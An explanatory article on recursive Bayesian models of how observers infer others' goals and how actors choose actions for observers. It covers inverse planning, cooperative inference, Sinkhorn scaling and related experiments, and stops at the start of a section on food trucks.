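# Recursive Bayesian models of social inference: how observers read actors and actors plan for observers

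## What does it mean to model social reasoning as alternating levels of inference?

Recursive Bayesian models of social inference are mathematical models of people who reason about each other's reasoning. An actor does something, such as walking down a street, and an observer watches and tries to work out what the actor wants. An actor who knows about the observer can choose actions that will lead the observer to a particular conclusion, and an observer who suspects this can take it into account. The models represent each step as a probability calculation whose result is the input to the next. Cognitive scientists build them to describe how people read and signal intentions. Some also use them as a benchmark for software. In *Evaluating and Modeling Social Intelligence*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built one model for both the observer's task and the actor's, and gave people and GPT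 language models the same puzzles.

### A walk to lunch, order by order

Wang and colleagues illustrate the actor's task with Carol, who would rather have a hamburger than a coffee and wants David to realize this quickly. In a street plan invented here for illustration, David watches from a window as Carol sets out from a corner. The main road runs from her corner past a café, two minutes away, to a burger restaurant, four minutes away. A side street leaves the same corner and rejoins the main road halfway between the café and the restaurant, and either one is five minutes away by that route.

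At order 0, Carol thinks only about lunch. She usually takes the main road because it is shorter, but occasionally takes the side street for no particular reason.

At order 1, David sees her first turn and asks which lunch would have led her to make it. He learns little if she takes the main road, since it is the quickest way to both places. If she takes the side street, he leans toward the burger, because that route adds one minute for a burger eater and three for a coffee drinker.

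At order 2, Carol has noticed David and wants him to know where she is going. She works out what he would conclude from each route. She takes the slower side street because on the main road he would stay unsure until she had passed the café door.

At order 3, David assumes that Carol is choosing her route to show him what she wants, so her staying on the main road is now informative too. If she had wanted a burger and wanted him to know it, she would have turned off.

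The actor reasons at even orders and the observer at odd orders, and the chain can logically continue past order 3. The hypothesis is what David is trying to find out, and here it has only two candidates, burger and café. In Wang and colleagues' observer task, each hypothesis is a complete ranking of five food trucks, so there are 120 hypotheses.

Both Carol and David are using theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to explain or predict their behavior. Wang and colleagues illustrate its first three orders with the example of wanting a banana. At order zero, I want a banana; at order one, I think that he wants one; and at order two, I think that he thinks that I want one.

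### Bayes' rule at the window

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a degree of belief in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and an observation *d*,

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

*P(h)* is the prior, the belief before the observation. *P(d | h)* is the likelihood, the probability of seeing *d* if *h* is true. Dividing by the sum over all the hypotheses makes the revised beliefs, the posteriors, add up to one.

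Suppose David initially thinks Carol is equally likely to be going to the burger restaurant or the café. He knows that 27 in 100 people bound for the burger restaurant take the side street, compared with 5 in 100 of those bound for the café. If Carol turns into the side street, multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.135 for the burger restaurant and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for the café, so David's belief in the burger restaurant rises to 0.135 / 0.160, or about 84%. If she stays on the main road, the likelihoods are 0.73 and 0.95, and his belief falls to 43%. At order 2, Carol uses this difference to choose her route, since by walking one extra minute she can make David nearly twice as confident that she is going to the burger restaurant.

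The prior can outweigh the evidence from the detour. If David knows that Carol has coffee at lunch nine days in ten, the same detour raises the probability of a burger only from 10% to about 38%, so coffee is still more likely.

### Planning in reverse

Where would David get the 27 and the 5? He could sit at the window for months and count. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, point out that several earlier programs for recognising plans worked in roughly this way. Their designers took the probability of each action under each goal as known, or estimated it from a large record of behaviour. Baker and colleagues derive it from an assumption instead: people tend to do what gets them to their goal efficiently. The observer imagines planning a trip to each possible goal, checks how well the observed actions fit each plan, and applies Bayes' rule:

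$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

This is inverse planning. Baker and colleagues compare it to vision, which recovers a scene from an image, the reverse of computer graphics. Assuming that people act sensibly helps in situations where there is no data. If roadworks close the main road, David doesn't need a new record of lunchtime traffic, because he can work out what a sensible person would do now.

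A perfectly efficient walker would be no use to him, though. Such a walker would never take the side street to either restaurant, so both likelihoods would be zero, and David would have nothing to say about a Carol who took it anyway. The usual remedy is softmax choice, a rule by which better actions are more probable but worse ones remain possible:

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, c(a,g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta\, c(a',g)}}$$

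Here *c(a, g)* is the cost of reaching goal *g* by action *a*, and β sets how consistently the actor chooses the lower-cost action. David's numbers follow from measuring cost in minutes and setting β = 1. A burger eater compares a four-minute route with the five-minute side street and takes the side street with probability 0.27. A coffee drinker, whose other route takes two minutes, takes the side street with probability 0.05.

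How much David learns from the same turn depends on β. At β = 0.2, people wander, the two probabilities become 0.45 and 0.35, and the detour raises David's belief only from 50% to 56%. At β = 3, hardly anybody takes the side street, but a burger eater is so much more likely to take it than a coffee drinker that David's belief rises above 99%.

An action is informative because it would have been a worse choice under some other goal. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a colleague who walks three blocks to a fancy café when the office has a free coffee machine. The walk is evidence that the colleague likes good coffee because it took extra effort.

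Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning on 16 people, who watched dots (introduced as aliens) cross a grid toward one of three lettered goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. When a dot went around a wall that had a gap, viewers rated goal B less likely early on, before the dot had turned toward any goal, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same steps did not lower B's rating. So people were comparing the path with one the dot had not taken, and calculating a path's likelihood from a model of planning involves the same comparison.

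A model in which the actor can change goals along the way correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, but a crude heuristic, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved toward, reached 0.96, so the overall fit does little to favor the model. The two differed on trials where the latest step was ambiguous and only the earlier path indicated a goal. In examples of that kind, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, while the heuristic predicted about equal ratings.

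A later experiment in the same study separated them much further. Viewers saw several routes by one alien and then judged which of two new routes it would take. An extension of the heuristic correlated with their judgments at 0.54, and a planning model that allowed for intermediate stops correlated at 0.96. But the model with changing goals, which fit best in the first experiment, also reached only 0.54. Inverse planning is a family of models, and how well each one fits depends a good deal on which goals the modeller lets the actor have.

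### Where the idea came from

Versions without the mathematics are older. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that people predict one another by assuming that agents pursue what they want in the most efficient way, given what they believe. In 1995 the psychologist György Gergely and colleagues reported that infants of about a year expect a moving shape to take the efficient way to its goal. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) turned the principle into a probabilistic model and inverted it, four years before the study with the walls and gaps. All of this work stops at order 1, because the actors, like the aliens, are assumed not to know that anyone is watching.

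Order 2 came from research on teaching. A teacher who picks an example for a pupil is an actor choosing behaviour based on what an observer will infer from it. Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman described a Bayesian model of this in 2008, and *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) tested it with a rectangle game. The teacher sees a rectangle and marks points as inside or outside it, and the learner guesses the rectangle from those points. Any point inside the rectangle is a true example, but two in opposite corners show its shape far better than two in the middle. Teachers' inside points were heavily concentrated in the corners (0.87 against 0.13 elsewhere, corrected for area). Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw rectangles with those points in the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did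 not.

In *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (2017), Yang, Yu and colleagues write this arrangement as two equations, one for the teacher's choice and one for the learner's belief. Solving either one requires the solution to the other. Wang and colleagues took their chain of orders from that work and applied it to routes on a grid.

These models don't imply that people recite "she thinks that I think" in their heads. Shafto and colleagues stress that their equations describe where the alternating inferences would settle, and that a mind might get there without explicit recursion. Baker and colleagues leave open whether David applies a theory of how rational people behave or uses his own planning machinery to work out what would make him turn there, and their model fits either account.

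*Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) builds a recursion for players of a game, who, unlike teachers and pupils, may want different outcomes. Its example is the stag hunt, in which a hunter can catch a rabbit alone but needs the other hunter to catch a stag, which is worth more. In the simulations, hunters who disregard each other's plans end up chasing rabbits, while hunters who model each other deeply enough go for the stag. Such modelling has no natural end, because my model of your plan includes your model of mine, which includes my model of yours. Yoshida and colleagues therefore limit the order of sophistication each player can attribute to the other. Within that limit, a player estimates the other's order from the moves so far. This adds an unknown that David does not face at order 1, where he infers only Carol's lunch.

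### Rival ways of counting

These traditions number their steps differently, so the observer at the window can be at level 0, 1 or 2 depending on the paper.

Wang and colleagues count from the actor, so the observer is at order 1. Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer*, use the same numbering to model an artificial agent that works out how its movements look to a human. The agent's view of its own intention is order 0, the human's view of that intention is order 1, and the agent's estimate of the human's view is order 2.

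Depth of mentalizing measures how far someone nests beliefs about a partner. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) places an agent that considers only its own policy at level −1. A plain observer, who models the partner but does not assume the partner models them in return, is at level 0. Alon and colleagues apply these levels to a shop. At level −1 a buyer picks a fruit by taste and walking distance, at level 0 the seller infers the buyer's taste from the choice and sets prices, and at level 1 the buyer picks with those prices in mind. Adding one to each of these levels gives the chain order. Some research on trust games has the same offset. In *Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust*, a level 0 player already learns about a partner, who is at "level −1".

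Level-k models are harder to match to these orders. Stahl and Wilson, and separately Nagel, proposed them in the mid-1990s for players of economic games, where both sides choose moves, so a level describes a player's sophistication rather than a role. In the version that *S Equilibrium* (2023) describes, level 0 picks a move at random, level 1 makes the best reply to random play, and level 2 makes the best reply to level 1. Carol at order 0 doesn't choose at random, since she has a lunch in mind. Someone who pursues a goal and treats everyone else as noise is already at level 1 in this scheme, and Yoshida and colleagues likewise call such a player first-order.

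However, modellers can define level 0 differently. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) points out that level 0 play is nonstrategic but need not be thoughtless, and some of its level 0 rules are fairly elaborate. If level 0 is Carol's ordinary walk to lunch, levels and chain orders match.

| Step | Chain order | Depth of mentalizing | Order in Yoshida and colleagues | Level-k, if level 0 has a goal / is random |
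|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor behaves without regard to the observer | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Observer infers the actor's goal | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Actor plans for that inference | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 / 3 |
| Observer allows for the planning | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 / 4 |

The last two columns are analogies more than exact conversions, because game players choose moves against each other and David only draws a conclusion. Renumbering the levels cannot make one variant, the cognitive hierarchy model, match the chain. As *M Equilibrium* (2018) explains, a player in that model responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, whereas each step in the chain uses only the step before it.

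The offsets matter when comparing results across fields. Wang and colleagues attribute order 2 or higher to people, which is level 1 or higher on the depth-of-mentalizing scale. An order with no further label is a chain order, which is even for Carol and odd for David.

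## How is each level computed from the one before?

David's inference at order 1 is Bayes' rule applied to Carol's habits. Carol's plan at order 2 is Bayes' rule again with the roles exchanged: she starts from what David would conclude from each route and works back to how often she should take it. Yang and colleagues call the pair of calculations cooperative inference. With A for the actor (their teacher), O for the observer (their learner), *d* for a route and *h* for a hypothesis, the equations are

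$$P_O(h \mid d) = \frac{P_A(d \mid h)\,P_0(h)}{Z_O(d)}, \qquad Z_O(d) = \sum_{h'} P_A(d \mid h')\,P_0(h')$$

$$P_A(d \mid h) = \frac{P_O(h \mid d)\,P_0(d)}{Z_A(h)}, \qquad Z_A(h) = \sum_{d'} P_O(h \mid d')\,P_0(d')$$

*P₀(h)* is the observer's prior over hypotheses. *P₀(d)* is the route prior, the weight each route has before anyone considers a hypothesis. The *Z* terms are normalising constants, which make David's beliefs add up to one for each route and Carol's route probabilities add up to one for each preference.

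Under the actor's equation, Carol favors more convincing routes but sometimes takes less convincing ones. If one route would leave David 90% sure of the truth and another 45% sure, and the two routes have equal prior probability, she takes the first twice as often as the second.

Yang and colleagues solve the two equations by fixed-point iteration. They put a starting table for the actor into the observer's equation, put the result into the actor's equation, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. They use the intermediate results only to reach the solution, while Wang and colleagues keep them and treat each one as a prediction about someone who reasons to exactly that depth. Their algorithm runs as follows.

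1. Take the likelihood matrix *M*, a table of how strongly each route goes with each hypothesis before either party reasons about the other. Scale each hypothesis's column so that it adds up to one. This is the actor at order 0.
2. Multiply each entry by the prior of its hypothesis, then divide each route's row by its total. This is the observer at order 1.
3. Multiply each entry by the route prior, then divide each hypothesis's column by its total. This is the actor at order 2.
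4. Return to step 2 with the new table to get order 3, and carry on.

The entries of *M* depend on the task, and Wang and colleagues construct them differently for food trucks and for restaurants.

### Three routes and two restaurants

Suppose Carol prefers either restaurant X or restaurant Y, and David thinks the two are equally likely. She can take a Short route, a Detour or some Other route, and the route prior gives each a probability of one third. At order 0, Carol takes Short 80% of the time and Detour 20% if she prefers X, and Short 40% of the time and Other 60% if she prefers Y.

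At order 1, if David sees Carol take the Short route, he compares 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for X with 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for Y and concludes that she prefers X with probability 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.667. Only customers who prefer X take Detour, so if he sees her take it, he is certain that she prefers X. Likewise, if he sees her take Other, he is certain that she prefers Y.

At order 2, a Carol who prefers X weighs each route by how strongly it would make David believe that she prefers X, which is 0.667 for Short, 1 for Detour and 0 for Other. The route prior is equal, so it doesn't change these proportions. Dividing by their total, 1.667, gives (0.4, 0.6, 0), so she now favours Detour instead of Short. The same calculation for a Carol who prefers Y gives (0.25, 0, 0.75).

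Carol needs both columns even though she has only one preference, because what David will infer from Short at order 3 depends on how often Y customers still take it at order 2. Wang and colleagues' algorithm therefore covers all the routes at every order, including those Carol will never take.

| Actor's order | Short, Detour, Other if she prefers X | Short, Detour, Other if she prefers Y | Observer's belief in X on seeing Short, one order later |
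|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.40, 0, 0.60 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0.75 | 0.615 |
| 4 | 0.38, 0.62, 0 | 0.28, 0, 0.72 | 0.578 |
| 6 | 0.37, 0.63, 0 | 0.30, 0, 0.70 | 0.553 |
| Limit | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 0.5 |

Most of the change in Carol's behaviour comes at order 2. After that, David's reading of Short moves toward 0.5, and every two further orders reduce the remaining distance by about a third. In the limit, he learns nothing from Short, because X and Y customers take it equally often.

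This result is surprising for two cooperative people, because a perfect code was available: X customers could always take Detour and Y customers could always take Other. Yang and colleagues measure success with a cooperative index, the average probability that the observer assigns to the true hypothesis. The index is 0.733 for an order-0 actor and an order-1 observer, and it rises to 0.85 when the same observer meets an order-2 actor. It is 0.833 in the limit, so later rounds of reasoning reverse a little of the first round's gain.

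### What the route prior does

This happens because the chain keeps adjusting people's habits until overall traffic matches the route prior, which gives each route a third of all trips. Averaged over both kinds of customer, 60% of trips at order 0 use Short, 10% use Detour and 30% use Other. At order 2 the shares are 32.5%, 30% and 37.5%, and in the limit each is exactly one third. A third of all trips must therefore use Short, however little it communicates. X customers make half of all trips, and only they can use Detour. Since Detour takes a third of all trips, X customers have a sixth left for Short. By the same arithmetic, so do Y customers.

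Changing the route prior from equal thirds to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) changes the outcome. David's order 1 stays the same, but a Carol who prefers X now weighs 0.667 × 0.5 for Short against 1 × 0.25 for Detour. Her order 2 is (0.57, 0.43, 0), so Short is still her most likely choice. Even in the limit, Detour only becomes as likely as Short, at (0.5, 0.5, 0).

As long as neither Detour nor Other has a prior above one half, the share of trips on which an X customer takes Detour approaches twice Detour's prior. Detour can therefore become the favourite only if its prior is above one quarter. If its prior is above one half, X customers cannot make enough trips to match it, so they end up taking Detour every time, and Short becomes a sign of Y.

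Wang and colleagues make the prior probability of each route proportional to $e^{-\alpha \times \text{length}}$, so α measures how much the actor dislikes walking farther. When α = 0, all routes have the same prior probability. If Detour and Other are each one step longer than Short, an α of about 0.69 gives the prior (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). An actor with a higher α is less willing to take a longer route for David's benefit.

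### A trap in the printed algorithm

Wang and colleagues print the two repeated steps like this, with *d* again for the route:

$$P_{2k+1}(h \mid d) := \frac{P_{2k}(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}, \qquad P_{2k+2}(d \mid h) := \frac{P_{2k+1}(h \mid d)\,P(d)}{P(h)}$$

Both lines look like Bayes' rule, but *P(d)* and *P(h)* are also the names of the fixed priors that the algorithm takes as inputs. A program that uses those fixed priors in both lines will multiply in the actor's step by exactly what it divided by in the observer's step. The two steps then cancel, so order 2 equals order 0 and Carol walks as if she had never noticed David.

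The mistake usually shows up in the intermediate values. With the equal route prior, the observer's line gives 0.8 × 0.5 / (1/3) = 1.2 for David's belief in X after Short, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

Nothing looks wrong, though, when the route prior equals the actual frequencies of the routes at order 0, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Order 1 still gives 0.667, 1 and 0 for X. Multiplying these by the frequencies gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.5, and dividing by 0.5 returns Carol's original (0.8, 0.2, 0). The second application of Bayes' rule has undone the first. The arithmetic is correct, because somebody who knows how busy each route is, and what share of the people on it prefer X, can work out how often X customers take each route.

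So Carol's behaviour changes only because each step renormalises against a separately specified prior that differs from the current traffic. Bayes' rule alone would never change it. The denominators must be totals recomputed from the current table at every step, as they are in Yang and colleagues' supplement, and all the figures in the table above follow that version. The results of the 2024 study presumably do too. At order 2 its model produces all four candidate routes in an example puzzle as α and another parameter vary, and α enters only through the route prior, which would cancel out under the literal reading.

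The same thing happens in rational speech act models of language, where a speaker chooses words for the conclusion a listener will draw, and the listener interprets them with that in mind. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy, 2020) compares the standard speaker, whose prior gives all words equal weight, with one whose prior weights each word by how often speakers currently use it. When the speaker chooses words in simple proportion to the listener's belief, as Carol chooses routes, the frequency-weighted recursion converges at its first step.

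### Where the chain settles

Rescaling the rows of a table, then its columns, then its rows again is a procedure known as Sinkhorn scaling, which *Optimal transport meets speech* (2026), a tutorial, dates to 1964. The aim is a table whose rows and columns all have required totals. Here the row totals are the route prior and the column totals are the prior over hypotheses. For the three routes with equal priors, the finished table is this one:

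| | X | Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Detour | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Other | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Dividing each column by its total gives Carol's limiting behaviour, and dividing each row by its total gives David's limiting beliefs.

Yang and colleagues prove that the process settles for square tables with uniform priors if each route can be paired with a different hypothesis so that all the paired entries are above zero. Each rescaling raises the product of these entries or leaves it unchanged, and the product cannot exceed one, so it must level off.

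Three routes and two restaurants do not make a square table. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, cover that case: every rectangular table without an empty row or column converges, though to a pair of tables, one for each party. (Pei Wang, who led that paper, is not the Junqi Wang who led the 2024 study.)

Zeros in the likelihood matrix are permanent, because multiplying zero by anything leaves zero. However deeply David reasons, he will never suspect a Y customer of taking Detour. Positive entries, though, can shrink toward zero. Yang and colleagues show this with a table of two signals and two meanings, which can be retold as routes. Both kinds of customer can take a shared road, but only Y customers can take a private one. At order 1, David sees a customer on the shared road and gives X and Y a 50% chance each. The Y customer then takes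 that road a third of the time, then a fifth, then a seventh, approaching zero. The shared road comes to mean X, because a customer who wanted Y would have taken the private road. Short gains no such meaning in the three-route example, because X customers there have a private route too.

The meaning of the shared road becomes clear only slowly, since after *k* rounds the Y customer still takes it with probability 1/(2*k* + 1), which is nearly 5% after ten rounds. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto note that scaling converges more slowly whenever some entries must go to zero. When none do, as with the three routes, the error shrinks by a roughly constant fraction each round.

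Apart from the zeros and the priors, the limit depends on *M* only through its cross ratios. For two routes and two hypotheses the cross ratio is

$$\frac{M_{11}\,M_{22}}{M_{12}\,M_{21}}$$

Rescaling a whole row or column multiplies the top and the bottom by the same amount, so the ratio survives every round. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto prove that two square tables have the same limit exactly when their cross ratios agree. (For larger tables they compare products along whole diagonals.)

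In the three-route table, any two routes have a zero between them, so there is no cross ratio to preserve and the limit depends only on the priors and the positions of the zeros. X customers who started out taking Short 99% of the time would still end up taking it one third of the time. Someone who saw only the limit could not recover the order-0 habits.

Carol's original street plan, with the main road and the side street, does have a cross ratio. With β = 1 it is *e*², or about 7.4, because the side street adds two more minutes to a coffee drinker's walk than to a burger eater's. If both priors are uniform, a burger eater takes the side street 27% of the time at order 0, 66% at order 2 and 73% in the limit. The limit depends only on the two-minute difference between the detours. It would be the same if the side street added ten minutes for one and twelve for the other, although hardly anyone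 would turn off at order 0. With a uniform route prior, then, the limit does not depend on the absolute length of the walk, which is a good reason to use a prior that falls with distance.

### Moving probability at the lowest cost

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, show that the limit also solves an optimisation problem. Optimal transport goes back to Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781 how to move a pile of dirt into a new shape with the least effort. Here the pile is the probability spread over the hypotheses, and the new shape is the route prior. The cost of sending hypothesis *h* by route *d* is

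$$C(d,h) = -\log P_O(h \mid d) + S(d)$$

where *S(d)* is the expense of the route itself. The logarithm measures how surprised the observer would be to learn the truth. With David's order 1 beliefs and no expense, sending X by Detour costs nothing, sending it by Short costs 0.41, and sending it by Other is infinitely expensive.

Minimising cost alone tends to produce rigid plans. The version that matches the chain also rewards a plan for spreading its probability around:

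$$P^{(\lambda)} = \arg\min_{P} \Big\{ \sum_{d,h} C(d,h)\,P(d,h) - \frac{1}{\lambda} H(P) \Big\}, \qquad H(P) = -\sum_{d,h} P(d,h)\log P(d,h)$$

The minimum is over all tables with the required row and column totals. *H* is entropy, which is larger for more evenly spread tables. This problem is called entropy-regularised optimal transport, and Marco Cuturi showed in 2013 that Sinkhorn scaling of the table $e^{-\lambda C}$ solves it. When the routes carry no expense, *C* is minus the logarithm of the observer's beliefs, so that table is the observer's beliefs with every entry raised to the power λ. At λ = 1 it is the observer's table, and the best transport plan is the limit of the chain. Wang, Wang and colleagues extend the result from uniform priors to arbitrary ones.

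Carol's final plan therefore doesn't depend on how sophisticated she first assumed David to be. His tables at order 1 and order 3 have the same cross ratios, so scaling either one gives the same result. Her plan at order 2 does depend on that assumption, because it is tailored to an observer at order 1.

Wang, Wang and colleagues call λ a greediness parameter. A large λ gives spreading almost no weight, so the plan concentrates on the pairing of routes and hypotheses whose entries have the largest product. As λ approaches zero, all the positive entries become equal and the plan no longer depends on how strongly each route suggests each hypothesis. In the street with two roads, a burger eater in the limit takes the side street 52% of the time at λ = 0.1, 73% at λ = 1 and 99% at λ = 5. The 2026 tutorial multiplies the entropy by λ where this formula divides by it, so a large λ there means more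 spreading. In the three-route example λ has no effect, because only one table has the required zeros and totals. High greediness makes signals clearer when both parties start from the same table, but it leads to larger misunderstandings when they don't.

At the limit, λ is also hard to tell apart from β, the softmax parameter at order 0. Both act as exponents on the cross ratios, so Carol's final behaviour depends only on their product and would not change if β were doubled and λ halved.

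Rational speech act models have a parameter resembling λ that sets how strictly the speaker prefers informative words. It applies in every round, so its effect compounds, whereas the transport problem applies λ only once, before the scaling starts. After ten rounds, the street's cross ratio of 7.4 rises above 200,000 if the strictness is 1.2, but falls to about 2 if it is 0.9, close to the value of 1 at which a signal carries no information. Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that the critical strictness is 1 in the basic setup, where there are as many words as meanings and no word is ruled out for any meaning. The best solution is a perfect code above that strictness and random speech below it.

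Zaslavsky and colleagues also show that no round of the recursion lowers the sum of the randomness of the speaker's choices and strictness times expected utility. Expected utility is the average log probability that the listener gives to the intended meaning, minus any cost of the words. It can fall by itself, so a round can make communication less successful, contrary to a common earlier conjecture.

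The three-route chain with equal priors, which is the same recursion at strictness 1, shows the effect. Expected utility falls from −0.217 with the actor at order 2 and the observer at order 3 to −0.231 at the limit, while randomness rises from 0.618 to 0.637. Their sum rises, but David understands Carol slightly less well. The limit is optimal for the transport problem, but that problem rewards variety and requires the traffic to match the route prior, neither of which helps David find out where Carol is having lunch.

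### How many steps earlier models take

If the chain is a scaling procedure, a model can stop it early. Wang, Wang and colleagues use this to classify several existing models, most of which were introduced as separate proposals.

| Model | What it describes | Steps of scaling | How the actor chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical reasoning | A teacher picking examples for a pupil | Until convergence | By probability |
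| Cooperative inference | The pair of equations above | Until convergence | By probability |
| Rational speech acts | Speakers and listeners | 1–2 | By probability |
| Bayesian teaching | Selecting data that will lead a learner to a target belief | 1 | By probability |
| Naive utility calculus | Reading people's costs and rewards from what they do | 1 | By probability |
| Machine teaching | Selecting training data for a learning algorithm | 1 | Always the best option |
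| Value alignment | A robot learning a person's objective from the person's actions | 1 | Always the best option |

The levels of the rational speech act model correspond directly to chain orders. A naive listener takes words literally (order 1), a pragmatic speaker picks words for that listener (order 2), and a pragmatic listener interprets the speaker's choice (order 3). Machine teaching stops at order 2 and takes the single best option instead of using probabilities. With the three routes, it would send every X customer by Detour and every Y customer by Other, which is the perfect code that the full recursion never reaches. The 2024 algorithm could run to convergence, but the study's demonstration of the restaurant-route model uses order 2, so in practice it belongs with the short recursions.

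Wang, Wang and colleagues regard the short models as approximations to the full recursion, and often poor ones. Their best example is number words. If "two of the apples are red" is literally true even when three are red, then with three apples on the table, the full recursion ends with each number meaning exactly that number, and a cooperative index of 1. The short version reaches an index of only 0.5. They consider the exact reading closer to how people behave in experiments. Both models predict that listeners who hear "some of the apples are red" will conclude "not all", so that example doesn't favor either model.

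In another game, a short calculation described people's answers better than the limit it is supposed to approximate. Zaslavsky and colleagues reanalysed a 2014 experiment by Adam Vogel and others in which people saw three faces and heard one word. One face had a mustache, one had glasses and a mustache, and one had a hat and glasses. "Glasses" fits two of them, but a speaker who meant the face with the hat could have said "hat", so a listener who reasons about the speaker should choose the face with glasses and a mustache. The model's match to people's answers improved over the first few rounds of calculation and then got worse. The standard version fitted best after a single round, with a correlation of 0.98.

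## How does an observer infer preferences from a path?

David, watching from his window, could assume that Carol knew where both restaurants were. But someone looking for a food truck may not know which trucks have come that day, so their path depends on their beliefs as well as their preferences. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended inverse planning to this case. Wang and colleagues adapted their food-truck task from that paper.

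### A student who cannot see behind the building

A hungry student leaves his office. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots, and one may be empty. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, pauses, and goes back to the Korean one.

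People who watched this as an animation judged that he liked Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he had set out thinking the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. The rule that a goal is whatever the walker last moved toward would never produce this answer, because the Mexican truck isn't in the scene.

The walk around the building reflects both the student's beliefs and his desires. Suppose a Korean lunch is worth 5 to him and the extra walk is worth −1, whatever he finds. If he thinks there is a 60% chance of a Mexican lunch worth 7, the expected gain is 0.6 × (7 − 5) = 1.2, which outweighs the walk, so he should go. If he thinks the chance is only 30% but the lunch is worth 9, the expected gain is 0.3 × (9 − 5), which is also 1.2. An observer who sees only the walk cannot tell whether the student slightly prefers Mexican food and thinks he will probably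 find it, or strongly prefers it and thinks he probably won't, so the observer has to consider beliefs and desires together. The return trip then rules out the possibility that he was hoping for Lebanese food, since he would have stayed.

Baker and colleagues model the student with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard tool in artificial intelligence for planning a series of actions without full knowledge of the world. At each step the student sees everything in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and picks his next move by softmax choice, weighing the value of each lunch against a small cost per step. The observer inverts this planner. For a single action *a*,

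$$P(b_0, b_1, u, v, s \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1, u)\; P(b_1 \mid v, b_0)\; P(v \mid s)\; P(b_0, u, s)$$

Here *s* is the situation, *v* is what the student sees in it, *b₀* and *b₁* are his beliefs before and after seeing it, and *u* is the value he puts on each truck. The factors, from right to left, are the observer's prior, what the student would see, what he would conclude from it, and what he would then do. The full model repeats this calculation along the path. It evaluates a grid of possible starting beliefs and truck values, and gives more weight to the combinations that make the observed steps more probable.

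### How well the inverted planner matches people

In the first experiment, 16 people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot. Baker and colleagues analysed 73 scenarios and left out five in which the path made no rational sense. They compared the full model with three simpler ones.

- *TrueBelief* assumes that the student always knows where the trucks are. Such a student would have no reason to go around the building and come back, so the model can only treat the trip as a slip.
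- *NoCost* makes walking free. A student who walks for free will look behind the building on the slightest chance, so his looking says little about what he expected to find.
- *MotionHeuristic* contains no mental states. It predicts ratings directly from movement toward or away from each truck, with ten weights fitted to the ratings.

In a second experiment, 176 people inferred the locations of three food carts from a walker's path alone. They knew that the walker preferred Afghani to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian food, and that the Afghani or Burmese cart might be closed. On one path, the walker looks north, goes on to look west, and returns north to eat. If the north cart had been an open Afghani cart, he would have eaten there immediately. If a better cart could still have been in the east, he would have checked there too. So the west must hold the Afghani cart, closed, and the north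 the Burmese one. People overwhelmingly chose this layout, which was also the most probable under the model.

The table gives each model's correlation with people's ratings, on scenarios held out from the fitting.

| Model | Desires | Starting beliefs | Cart layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

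MotionHeuristic predicts people's belief ratings as well as the full model does, although its predictions fall into two clusters while people's ratings are more graded. The belief ratings alone would therefore be weak evidence that people simulate a planner. The stronger evidence is that one model handles all three kinds of judgment, whereas the heuristic does worst on desires and needed 48 new weights for the carts.

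The 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks, because it mostly reflects differences between types of scenario. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, the model's predictions about desire had no detectable relation to people's ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). Small changes in the layout hardly affected what people thought the student liked. They did affect what people thought he believed, and the model predicted some of that variation (0.28).

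The model also reproduces some subtle judgments about pauses, though it has no rule for them. When the animation ends with the student pausing at the sight of the Lebanese truck, people take the pause as weak evidence that he was hoping for something else. If he pauses in front of an empty spot instead, they infer nothing from it about which of the two missing trucks he wanted.

### Five trucks and four parking spots

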